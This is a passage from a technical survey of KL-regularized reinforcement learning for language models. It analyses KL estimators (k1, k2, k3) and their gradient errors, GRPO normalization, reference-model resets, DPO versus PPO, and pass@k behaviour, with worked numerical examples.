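Rege illustrates the advantage with a model that has a vocabulary of two tokens and a hidden path 50 tokens long. On the path, the model gives the next correct token a probability of 75%, and after any mistake it chooses at random. A learner that can sample only whole responses needs at least 440,000 of them to tell apart, with two-thirds reliability, two such models that differ only at the last step. A learner that can return to a chosen prefix can recover the entire path with the same reliability from 2,050 next-token samples. Rege proves that a similar exponential gap exists for maximizing J, with the reward, penalty and policy class unchanged. Developers who hold a model's parameters can return to any prefix, but standard PPO and GRPO runs sample whole responses from the prompt.

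Feedback during the response can have a similar effect. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that policy gradient avoids the exponential dependence on length if a checker can confirm after each token that the response is still correct.

### Prompts outside the training set

The formula gives each prompt its own optimum, but a run uses a finite set of prompts, and its objective doesn't depend on the model's answers to any others. If the policy were a separate table for each prompt, it would stay at π₀ on every prompt outside the set. A network shares parameters across prompts, so training also changes its answers to prompts outside the set.

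Two networks can match π* on every training prompt and still answer a new one differently. The architecture, the starting parameters and the order of the prompts can affect which network a run produces.

The theorems above apply to new prompts by assuming that they resemble the old ones. Zhao and colleagues assume that a single reward function from the known class applies to all prompts. Foster and colleagues assume that reward differences are linear in known features, so a score on one prompt gives information about others. The number of prompts SpannerSampling needs then grows with d²/β³ and doesn't depend on C.

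These guarantees also concern the average over prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a model that stays at π₀ on 0.1% of prompts loses at most 0.001 in average J, even if it fails every one of them. So a small average shortfall is weak evidence about how the model performs on rare kinds of prompt.

Coverage on the new prompt also matters. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that training improves the policy on test prompts where the sampling policy already gives the correct response with reasonable probability. In their simulations with a reward only for the final answer, the average probability of a correct response stayed near zero on prompts where it began near zero, despite training on easier prompts, and the overall test error leveled off. With feedback after each token, the test error kept falling. The features in their model are fixed, but those of a full network can change during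 training, which could make transfer between prompts better or worse.

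## Training rules that aim at a different optimum

Many training programs described as KL-regularized do not follow the gradient of J, even on average. They compute the penalty or scale the reward in ways that change the policy that training converges to. Such a program would not reach π* even with unlimited samples and time and a network able to represent π*.

### Three estimates of the penalty

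The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, so programs estimate it from responses drawn from the policy. Write ρ for π₀(y)/π(y), the ratio of a response's reference probability to its current one. Developers use three estimates, known as k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The next table again uses responses A and B, which the reference model gives equally often, and a policy that gives A 90% of the time.

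| Response | Probability under π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

The averages of k1 and k3 equal the true divergence, 0.368 nats, while the average of k2 is too low. k3 is never negative, and when the two policies are close it varies much less from sample to sample than k1.

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, however, and a good estimate of a quantity doesn't always have the right gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the value of k for each response and how often the policy gives that response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

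∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

If a program adds k to its loss and differentiates, it treats the sampled responses as fixed and computes only the first term. That term is different for each estimate:

- For k1, ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero. The program applies no penalty and only adds noise.
- For k2, ∇k2 = log(π/π₀) ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀). The estimate with the wrong value has the right gradient.
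- For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − ρ) ∇log π. Averaging ρ ∇log π over the policy's samples is the same as averaging ∇log π over the reference model's samples. The result is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀‖π).

Tang and Munos (2025) derive all three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, although they swap the names "forward" and "reverse". They call the effect of k3 incidental. The extra term in k3, ρ − 1, averages to zero, so multiplying it by any number λ leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased. Differentiating the new estimate would give λ times the forward-KL gradient. They found the mistake in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, which puts k3 in the loss.

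Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did with k1, keeps the second term instead. For k1 that term is the whole gradient, so the method is correct. For k3 it is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. When a response is a single choice, training then maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) + β KL(π₀‖π)

This objective has no maximum, because the last term grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that π₀ can give approaches zero. In the example, when the policy gives A a probability of 90%, the intended penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model.

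### Where k3 in the loss leads

In a table with a separate score for each response, training with k3 in the loss changes the score of response a at the rate

π(a) (M(a) − E[M]), where M(y) = r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y)

At an interior rest point, M has the same value c for every response. Solving for π gives

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (c − r(y))

Since π₀/π averages to 1 under π, c equals the expected reward plus β. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same formula for a forward KL penalty, but developers who use k3 usually intend a reverse KL penalty.

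In the example with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, c is about 2.21. The policy comes to rest at 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, while π* is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The rest point has a higher expected reward than π* (1.21 compared with 1.06) but a lower J (0.718 compared with 0.768).

For pass-or-fail rewards, the formula gives a pass rate of

q = ½ ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βp ) )

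| Reference pass rate p | π* at β = 0.1 | k3 in the loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 99.9995% | 99.1% |

The two penalties differ greatly on hard problems. Reverse KL grows when the policy makes a rare response common, and raising a correct response from one in a million to a 90% pass rate gives a penalty of about 12 nats. Forward KL grows when the policy makes the reference model's usual responses rare, and reducing them to a tenth of their probability gives a penalty of only 2.3 nats. On easy problems, the optimal policy under forward KL keeps many more failures than π* does, because removing them entirely would make the penalty infinite.

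Forward KL also has a larger gradient than reverse KL when the policy has almost stopped giving one of the responses. If the policy gives A 99.9% of the time, the exact forward-KL gradient is about 70 times as large. But k3 averages over the policy's own samples, so almost all of this gradient comes from the one sample in a thousand that is B, and most small batches contain no B.

### How much the estimator matters in practice

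Tang and Munos tested the estimates on a table of 100 responses with random rewards, starting training from the reference policy. With the correct gradient, the divergence from π* fell to a level that depended on the number of samples per update. With k3 in the loss, the divergence leveled off at a higher value, and the policy approached the forward-KL optimum instead.

The difference disappeared when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each level of divergence. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. The difference was clear when the two models started far apart. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing reverse KL worked with the correct gradient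 but made little progress with k3 in the loss.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 separately in the reward and in the loss on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partially or completely at every β, as one would expect from its unbounded objective. With k1 in the loss, several runs were unstable, probably because of the added noise. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage with Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. With Llama, it was 16% and 4%.

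The correct gradient scores higher, but these scores don't measure distance from π*. The comparison also uses the same β for both arrangements, even though the same β doesn't give the same strength of penalty in each. Shah and colleagues found that lowering β raised scores in both arrangements, so part of the correct gradient's advantage could come from a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model.

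Shah and colleagues did not test k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested it in models that generate text by gradual refinement instead of one token at a time. Training was stable with k2, but not with k1 or k3 in the loss. k3 did worse than in Shah and colleagues' runs, probably because ρ covered a whole sequence. A ratio of 1.05 per token becomes about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

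*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction from the company that introduced GRPO. It multiplies k3 by w, the sampled token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. When the two policies are the same, w equals 1, but its gradient is not zero. By the product rule,

∇(w·k3) = (k3 + 1 − ρ) ∇log π = log(π/π₀) ∇log π

The correction restores the missing term and gives the same gradient as k2. It matters most for tokens that have become rare. For a sampled token that is 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, uncorrected k3 multiplies ∇log π by −999, while the corrected version multiplies it by −6.9.

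*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on post-training, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the gradient of the KL penalty wrong. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward.

### Penalties that ignore later tokens

Even the correct gradient for each token can miss the optimum for whole responses. Tang and Munos point out that the choice of a token affects how much divergence the policy will incur later, and a token-by-token loss ignores this effect. Training then rests where

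π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

Here Q is the expected reward if the trained policy generates the rest of the response. The optimum instead uses the soft value, which also subtracts the KL penalty for later divergence.

Changing the reward in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky token shows how much this matters. Let the safe token have a reward of 0.8, keep β at 0.1, and suppose again that the reference model follows the risky token with the successful one only 10% of the time. The trained policy almost always picks the successful token, so Q is nearly 1 for the risky choice. But raising the successful token's probability from 10% to nearly 100% adds 2.3 nats of KL divergence, which is equivalent to losing 0.23 of reward, so the risky token's soft value is only 0.77. The optimal policy picks the risky token 43% of the time, while the token-by-token rule leads to picking it 88%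 of the time.

k2 in the loss and the correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* both work token by token, so neither removes this error. Putting k1 in the reward does, provided each token's update includes the penalties of all the tokens after it. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, the full-sequence gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token loss.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

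GRPO also changes the reward. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Subtracting the mean doesn't move the rest point, but dividing by the standard deviation does.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find the policies at which GRPO with k3 in the loss comes to rest. They ignore clipping, which has no effect when updates are small enough. If Ā(y) is the average advantage of a response y when the rest of its group comes from the same policy, then

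π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − Ā(y)/β)

When GRPO uses groups of two, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their rewards. In the earlier example of two essays, the rewards are 0.81 and 0.80, and the reference model writes the higher-scoring essay one time in a thousand. At β = 0.1, π* writes the better essay 0.1% of the time, while GRPO with groups of two converges to writing it 90% of the time. GRPO would reach the same 90% if the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

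In very large groups, dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ has the same effect on the rest point as using a penalty strength of βσ. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy becomes more consistent, because σ shrinks. When one of two answers has a higher reward, its final probability is at least 1/(1 + β²), provided the reference model gave it any probability at all. This lower bound is 99.8% at β = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. In the three-response example at β = 1, large groups move the rest point to 0.23, 0.22 and 0.55.

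Vojnovic and Yun show that we can restore the usual optimum by both applying the k3 correction that DeepSeek later adopted and no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Shah and colleagues used in some runs, omits this division.

Correcting only the penalty can leave several rest points. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies this case for pass-or-fail rewards, with an exact reverse KL penalty and no clipping. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the final pass rate q satisfies

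q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp( 1/(βσ) ), where σ = √( q(1 − q) )

Mroueh proves that every solution is higher than the reference pass rate p, but the equation may have more than one. For example, when p = 1% and β = 0.5, the solutions are about 38%, 91% and nearly 100%, while π* passes 7% of the time.

Which solution training reaches depends on the size of its steps. With very small updates, σ changes along with the policy, so the pass rate climbs from 1% and stops at 38%. In Mroueh's analysis, each round instead holds σ fixed and fully maximizes the objective before σ is recalculated. At a pass rate of 1%, σ is 0.1, so the effective penalty in the first round is very weak and the pass rate rises almost to 100%, where it stays. The solution at 91% is unstable, so a policy that starts near it moves toward one of the other two. This path dependence comes from the training rule itself and doesn't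 require sampling noise or a limited network.

Full rounds can also fail to settle. Mroueh reports divergence for p = 0.1% and β = 5. Iterating the equation takes the pass rate from 0.1% to 35%, back to 0.15%, then to 14%. A high pass rate raises σ, which strengthens the effective penalty in the next round, while a low pass rate lowers σ and weakens the penalty.

Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems at β = 0.1. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the training set. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those with no successes in the initial samples. The average distance from the predicted rates fell, then leveled off. At this β, the equation predicts a success rate near 100% for any question the reference model solves even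 once in a million attempts, so the model ended far from the prediction. The model was tested after a short run on questions outside the training set, so the results can't show whether longer training would have closed the gap on the training questions.

### When the reference model moves

Some developers replace the reference model during training. K exact rounds, each using the previous round's result as its reference, have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the three-response example at β = 1, the best response has probability 0.34 after one round, 0.66 after two and 0.9999 after ten.

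In practice, rounds end before they converge, so the target depends on the reset schedule as well as on β. Under the natural-gradient flow described earlier, a run of 80 units of time at β = 0.1 ends almost exactly at the optimum for β = 0.1. If developers reset the reference every 10 units, the same amount of training ends at the optimum for β = 0.02.

ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference in the same way and also restarts the optimizer's internal state. It reports that this lets the model keep improving while the penalty still stabilizes training.

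We would also expect training to stall near the optimum for a fixed reference, where the reward and the penalty balance. Resetting the reference then gives the model a new optimum, further from the original model, rather than helping it reach the old one. A reset also makes earlier mistakes permanent. If training has nearly lost a solution, a penalty toward the original model still favors restoring it, however weakly. After a reset, the solution's tiny probability is part of the new reference, and the new optimum preserves it.

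*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy, which shifts continuously instead of in jumps. When the policy is a table of scores trained with the natural gradient, the penalty toward this average slows training but never stops it. If the average closes a fraction α of its distance from the policy per unit of time, the log odds between two responses eventually grow at α/(α + β) times the unpenalized rate. For α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, they grow at about 9% of that rate.

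The reference can also be the policy that generated the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its GRPO baseline a penalty toward this policy, with β = 0.04, in runs trained from scratch. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks with a sparse reward at the end, and its error rose during training. The penalty kept repeated updates from moving the policy too far from the data used to compute the advantages, but it did not pull the policy toward any earlier model.

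### Fitting the log ratio

Zhang's method, KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), is meant for agents whose tasks take minutes and finish at unpredictable times. Their data come from versions of the policy that are several updates old, and the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities than the training software does even when the parameters are the same. KLPO's reference is the policy that generated the data, called the sampler and written μ here. The target of an update on whole responses is μ exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives one equation for every response:

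β log( π(y)/μ(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z

KLPO fits this equation by least squares on the sampler's responses. The unknown β log Z acts as the intercept of the regression. With the best intercept, the loss is proportional to the variance of r − β log(π/μ) over those responses.

In the three-response example at β = 1, with the reference model as the sampler, this variance is 0.45 before training. It falls to 0.043 for the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and to zero at π*, where the difference is the same for every response. The regression uses only the logarithm of π/μ, whereas an importance-weighted method multiplies each sample's gradient by the ratio itself, which can become very large over a long response.

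If the network can represent the target, the regression has the target as its optimum under any sampling distribution that covers all the responses. If it can't, the regression and J may have different optimal policies, because maximizing J minimizes the reverse KL divergence to the target, while the regression minimizes an average squared log ratio over the sampler's responses. Coverage also remains a problem, since the regression isn't trained on responses the sampler never produces.

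Several earlier methods have the same structure. REBEL fits the difference in log ratio between two responses to their difference in reward. SPPO uses a response's win rate in comparisons as the reward, and in practice sets the normalizer to a constant instead of fitting it.

KLPO updates on data from several old versions of the policy at once, each with its own target. In general, no single policy satisfies the equations for all of these targets, so each update produces a compromise that depends on which versions' data arrived in time. The targets also change as the sampler is updated, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the original model over a long training run.

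### Training without a penalty

Other methods, such as DAPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, remove the KL penalty altogether. The survey lists some of the techniques they rely on for stability, including clipping and selecting which samples to train on. *Scaling Up RL* reports that DAPO's techniques slowed the loss of variety, but that an explicit KL penalty was stronger and more stable.

Without a penalty, all policies that always pass the check earn the same reward, so which one training reaches depends on the path it takes. For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation no longer changes the final policy, because it only changes how fast training moves along the same path. In the exact flows described earlier, the natural gradient leads to the filtered model, while the ordinary gradient leads to a policy that always gives the correct answer that was most likely at the start.

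Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that training on a model's own samples favors, among the many policies that solve a new task, those with a small KL divergence from the starting model, while supervised training on other people's answers doesn't favor such policies and can end far from the starting model. They report that in experiments with language models and robot-control models, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised training with similar performance on the new task, and that the amount of forgetting depended on the divergence.

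The earlier mathematics problem, where the reference model gives a common correct solution 9% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, fits the claim well. The closest policy that always passes is the filtered model, which is 2.30 nats from the reference. The ordinary gradient ends at a policy that gives only the common solution, at 2.41 nats. Supervised training on examples of the rare solution would end at 4.61 nats.

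But a policy can be close to the starting model and still lose most of that model's correct solutions, as this one does. Training with the ordinary gradient also doesn't always end close to the nearest policy. If 1,000 solutions are almost equally likely at first, training until only one remains adds about 6.9 nats (log 1,000) to the smallest possible divergence.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is less confident that training without a penalty stays close. It warns that unconstrained updates can move a model far from its starting point and make it forget abilities, but it also objects to the usual penalty, under which the optimal policy always keeps some wrong answers. Its alternative, CoKL, compares the two models only on their correct responses:

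pass rate − β KL( correct responses of π₀ ‖ correct responses of π )

The new penalty lets the policy drop wrong answers freely but penalizes it for changing the relative probabilities of correct ones. For every positive β, the filtered model is the only maximizer of the objective. Without a penalty, many policies tie for the maximum, and the path of training determines which one it reaches. Estimating the new penalty requires correct responses from the reference model. The method collects these before training and discards any prompt for which it finds none, so it has no correct responses to preserve on the hardest problems.

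## Whether trained models match the formula

If a training run reaches π*, three predictions should hold:

- Two methods that use the same reward, reference model and β produce the same policy.
- For each prompt, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) rises in a straight line with the reward, with a slope of 1/β.
- With a pass-or-fail reward, the trained model solves each training problem within k attempts at least as often as the reference model does, for every k.

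### What direct preference optimization minimizes

PPO and DPO are meant to solve the same problem, so they offer a test of whether methods agree. DPO fits the policy directly to pairs of responses, because Z cancels from the difference between their rewards. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the difference in reward that a policy π implies is the margin

m = β log( π(w)/π₀(w) ) − β log( π(l)/π₀(l) )

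Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons, a labeler prefers w with probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Rafailov and colleagues therefore train the policy to minimize −log σ(m), averaged over a dataset of pairs. The policy π starts equal to π₀, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin grows. They found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

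To find the minimizer, suppose a fraction α of labelers prefer response a to response b. The expected loss for that pair is

−α log σ(m) − (1 − α) log(1 − σ(m))

This is smallest when σ(m) = α. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, then α = σ(r(a) − r(b)), so the best margin is r(a) − r(b). That margin gives a and b the same odds as π* does, and a policy with the right odds for every pair is π*. DPO's minimizer is therefore π* under four conditions:

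- Labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for the reward r.
- The data show what fraction of labelers prefer each response.
- The comparisons link all the responses that π₀ can produce.
- The network can represent π*.

Most preference datasets give only one label or a majority vote for each pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network that could fit every label separately would push the probability of the rejected response, relative to the preferred one, toward zero for any value of β. The policy would then depend on when training stops. A network that treats similar pairs alike can partly avoid this by averaging over their labels.

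Missing comparisons cause a different problem. In the earlier example with three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, π* gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Suppose labelers compare only responses 2 and 3. The policy (0.98, 0.0105, 0.0095) has the same odds between those two, so it has the same DPO loss as π*. But it produces the worst response 98% of the time, and its J is −0.39, compared with 0.77 for π*. PPO would sample the worst response and make it less likely, but DPO never samples from the policy, so nothing in its loss corrects the error.

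In this example, both compared responses become much less likely than under the reference model. Similar drops happen in practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites several reports of DPO lowering the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, so probability moves to responses outside the dataset.

### DPO against PPO

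Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. They varied the strength of regularization for each method and measured reward and KL divergence on test prompts after every 100 training steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's score.

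π* earns the highest possible reward for its divergence, so the PPO runs that used the true reward fell short of the optimum, at least on the test prompts. The result doesn't show that DPO reached it, because nobody knows how far DPO's curve was from the best possible one. The two methods also had different targets. The classifier labeled the more positive text as preferred every time, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that labelers sometimes choose the lower-scoring response. With such labels, DPO's loss keeps rewarding larger margins and has no minimum at the π* for the classifier's score.

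The next comparison used GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones, first on Reddit posts and then on news articles, which neither method's training data included. Temperature controls how random the output is. At 0 the model always picks its most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from the policy itself.

| Task | Temperature | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
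|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0 | about 61% | 57% |
| News articles | 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles | 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The two policies were therefore quite different distributions, even though their most likely summaries were similar in quality. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because Rafailov and colleagues didn't try to give the two methods the same target. They barely tuned DPO's β, and PPO used a learned reward model, whose errors may differ from those of DPO's implied reward.

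### Do the models rank responses as the optimum would?

Chen and colleagues tested preference-trained models more directly. For each pair in a dataset, they checked whether the model gave the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They call the share of pairs that pass this check the ranking accuracy. They compared it with the ranking accuracy of the optimum, which they calculated from

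π*(w)/π*(l) = π₀(w)/π₀(l) · ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β)

The table lists public models trained with DPO or RLHF. The calculation depends on β, so the last two columns give the lowest and the median result over a range of β values.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Optimum, lowest | Optimum, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67% | 93% |
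| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% |

Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability and helps explain accuracies below 50%. After adjusting for length, the actual accuracies rise to 53% or 54%, still well below the optimum's.

The gap is large, but part of it may come from the calculation. When all the labelers agreed on a pair, Chen and colleagues set α just below 1, which makes the optimum favor the preferred response enormously. Agreement among a few labelers is much weaker evidence than an α that high implies. If 80% of people prefer a response, four labelers will all choose it 41% of the time. The calculation also assumes that developers trained the models on preferences like those in the test.

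A second experiment avoids the mismatch between training and test data. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO and measured how well the models ranked the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It corrected many more only after it had begun to overfit.

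They explain this with a short theorem. Let c be the logarithm of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred response's under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). The optimum would correct the reference model's ranking when more than a fraction σ(βc) of labelers choose the preferred response. The following figures are for β = 0.1.

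| c, in nats | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Share of labelers needed for the optimum to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73.1% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 95.3% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

The optimum itself can therefore have low ranking accuracy. If 75% of people prefer a response, π* at β = 0.1 ranks it first only when c is below about 11 nats, and the reference model's log-probabilities for two long responses can easily differ by more than that. Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO's objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings and that training ends far from the theoretical optimum. The theorem supports the first conclusion, but establishing the second would require the true preference shares for the training pairs, which can't be determined from single labels.

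They also tracked the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the Pythia model's responses to a baseline's. The win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, the ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still going down. This fits the three-response example, where the DPO loss on the compared pairs can be low even when J is low.

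In another set of runs, they multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a number γ between 0 and 2. With this change, the derivation gives the target π₀(y)^γ exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to add to one. At γ = 0 the reference model drops out, as in the matching policy of Xiao and colleagues. The win rate followed the ranking accuracy more closely at higher values of γ.

### The slope of the log ratio

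Testing the second prediction requires only a set of responses to one prompt, their rewards, and the probabilities that the trained and reference models give them. The responses can come from any source, because at the optimum the prediction holds for every response. With graded rewards, plotting the log of the ratio of trained to reference probability against reward should give a line with slope 1/β. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ratio should take just two values. For example, if the reference model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.228, every passing response should be nine times as likely as under the reference model, and every failing one a ninth as likely.

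The two-value pattern combines two separate predictions. Equal log ratios among passing responses mean that training preserved their relative odds. The gap in log ratio between passing and failing responses shows which target training approached. Under the formula, the gap should be 10 nats at β = 0.1. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, a run that puts the k3 estimate in the loss would instead settle at a gap of 4.5 nats, although the log ratios within each group would still be equal.

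The same data give an estimate of how much J falls short. The modified score R = r − β log(π/π₀) is the same for every response at π*. Close to the optimum,

J(π*) − J(π) ≈ Var(R) / (2β)

where the variance is over responses drawn from π. For the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the three-response example, Var(R) is 0.106, so the estimated shortfall is 0.053. The exact value is also 0.053. The estimate doesn't require Z, but it misses responses that the policy has stopped producing.

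The ranking and win-rate results above don't measure this slope. A ranking shows which of two responses is more likely, but not by how much, and it also reflects the reference model's preference. A win rate depends on the quality of the responses and can be the same for very different distributions.

Pass rates provide a partial test. Tan and Hong prove that for a policy on the natural-gradient path, the divergence from π* reduces to the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with the current pass rate q and one with the optimum's pass rate q*. For any other policy, the divergence has further terms:

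KL(π‖π*) = KL(coin q‖coin q*) + q · KL(passing responses) + (1 − q) · KL(failing responses)

The last two terms measure how much the mix of passing responses and the mix of failing responses each differ from the reference model's. They are never negative, so the pass rate alone gives a lower bound on the distance from π*. A pass rate far from q* shows that training missed the optimum, but a matching pass rate doesn't show that training reached it. In the earlier mathematics problem, ordinary gradient flow can match the optimum's pass rate of 90%, which makes the first term zero, and still produce the rare solution far less often than π* does.

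The straight line also predicts what happens if we change β after training. Choose a new penalty strength β′, set λ = β/β′, and combine the two models:

π₀(y)^(1−λ) · π(y)^λ, rescaled to add to one

If π is the optimum for β, this is the optimum for β′. In the three-response example, starting from π* at β = 1 and setting λ = 2 gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the optimum for β = 0.5. Chen and colleagues mention that Liu and colleagues recommended in 2024 controlling regularization this way, by using the reference model when generating text.

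Good output from such a mixture would not confirm the formula, because the mixture, like every policy, is optimal for some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. A stronger test would compare the mixture with a model trained at β′. This comparison would still be approximate if the program mixed the models one token at a time, because each token would then have its own normalizer.

### Success within k attempts

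The third prediction follows from the earlier result that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum never lowers the pass rate on a training problem. The optimum therefore can't lower pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) on any training problem or on average over a set of them.

This prediction also holds under several changes to the training rule. The rest points described earlier for k3 in the loss and for GRPO's division by the standard deviation also have pass rates above the reference model's. Without any penalty, a policy that maximizes expected reward always passes. So if training makes a model less likely to solve one of its training problems, the model has not reached any of these targets.

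Published tests mostly use problems that weren't used in training. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each benchmark problem. The trained model usually did better than the base model on a single attempt but worse with 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. They note that Yue and colleagues reported the same contrast in 2025.

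Other results went the opposite way. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. After training, Gemma also solved more BoxNet problems with 1,024 attempts, but its single-attempt success rate fell. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, Qwen's success rate with 1,024 attempts rose or fell depending on whether the training data included code. Cheng and colleagues also cite the ProRL experiments, which reported broader coverage after prolonged training.

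A simple calculation shows how both measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on easy problems | 30% | 80% |
| Pass rate on hard problems | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Average pass@1 | 15% | 40% |
| Average pass@1024 | 98% | 63% |

Pass@1 mostly reflects the easy problems, while pass@1024 depends on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. A small absolute change in the pass rate on those problems makes a large difference to pass@1024.

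Such a drop can occur on new problems even when training has reached its optimum on every training problem. Cheng and colleagues prove this in their model of a policy that chooses a strategy and then answers. Suppose training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of the benchmark problems, and the base model's pass rate was below 0.29% on at most 5% of all the benchmark problems. Then pass@1024 falls by more than 10 percentage points. They also prove that pass@1024 can rise without any new strategy, when training makes rare valid strategies more common.

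Final-answer checks also count lucky guesses. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that comparisons can change when researchers also grade the reasoning. That matters for claims about ability, but the right check for testing the formula is the one used in training, because π* raises the probability of every response that passes it, including lucky guesses.

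Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training that precedes it. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, applied GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 to checkpoints saved along the way, and tested the resulting models on grade-school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. For example, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% at the checkpoint saved after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. When the model first learned from written solutions to the same training questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

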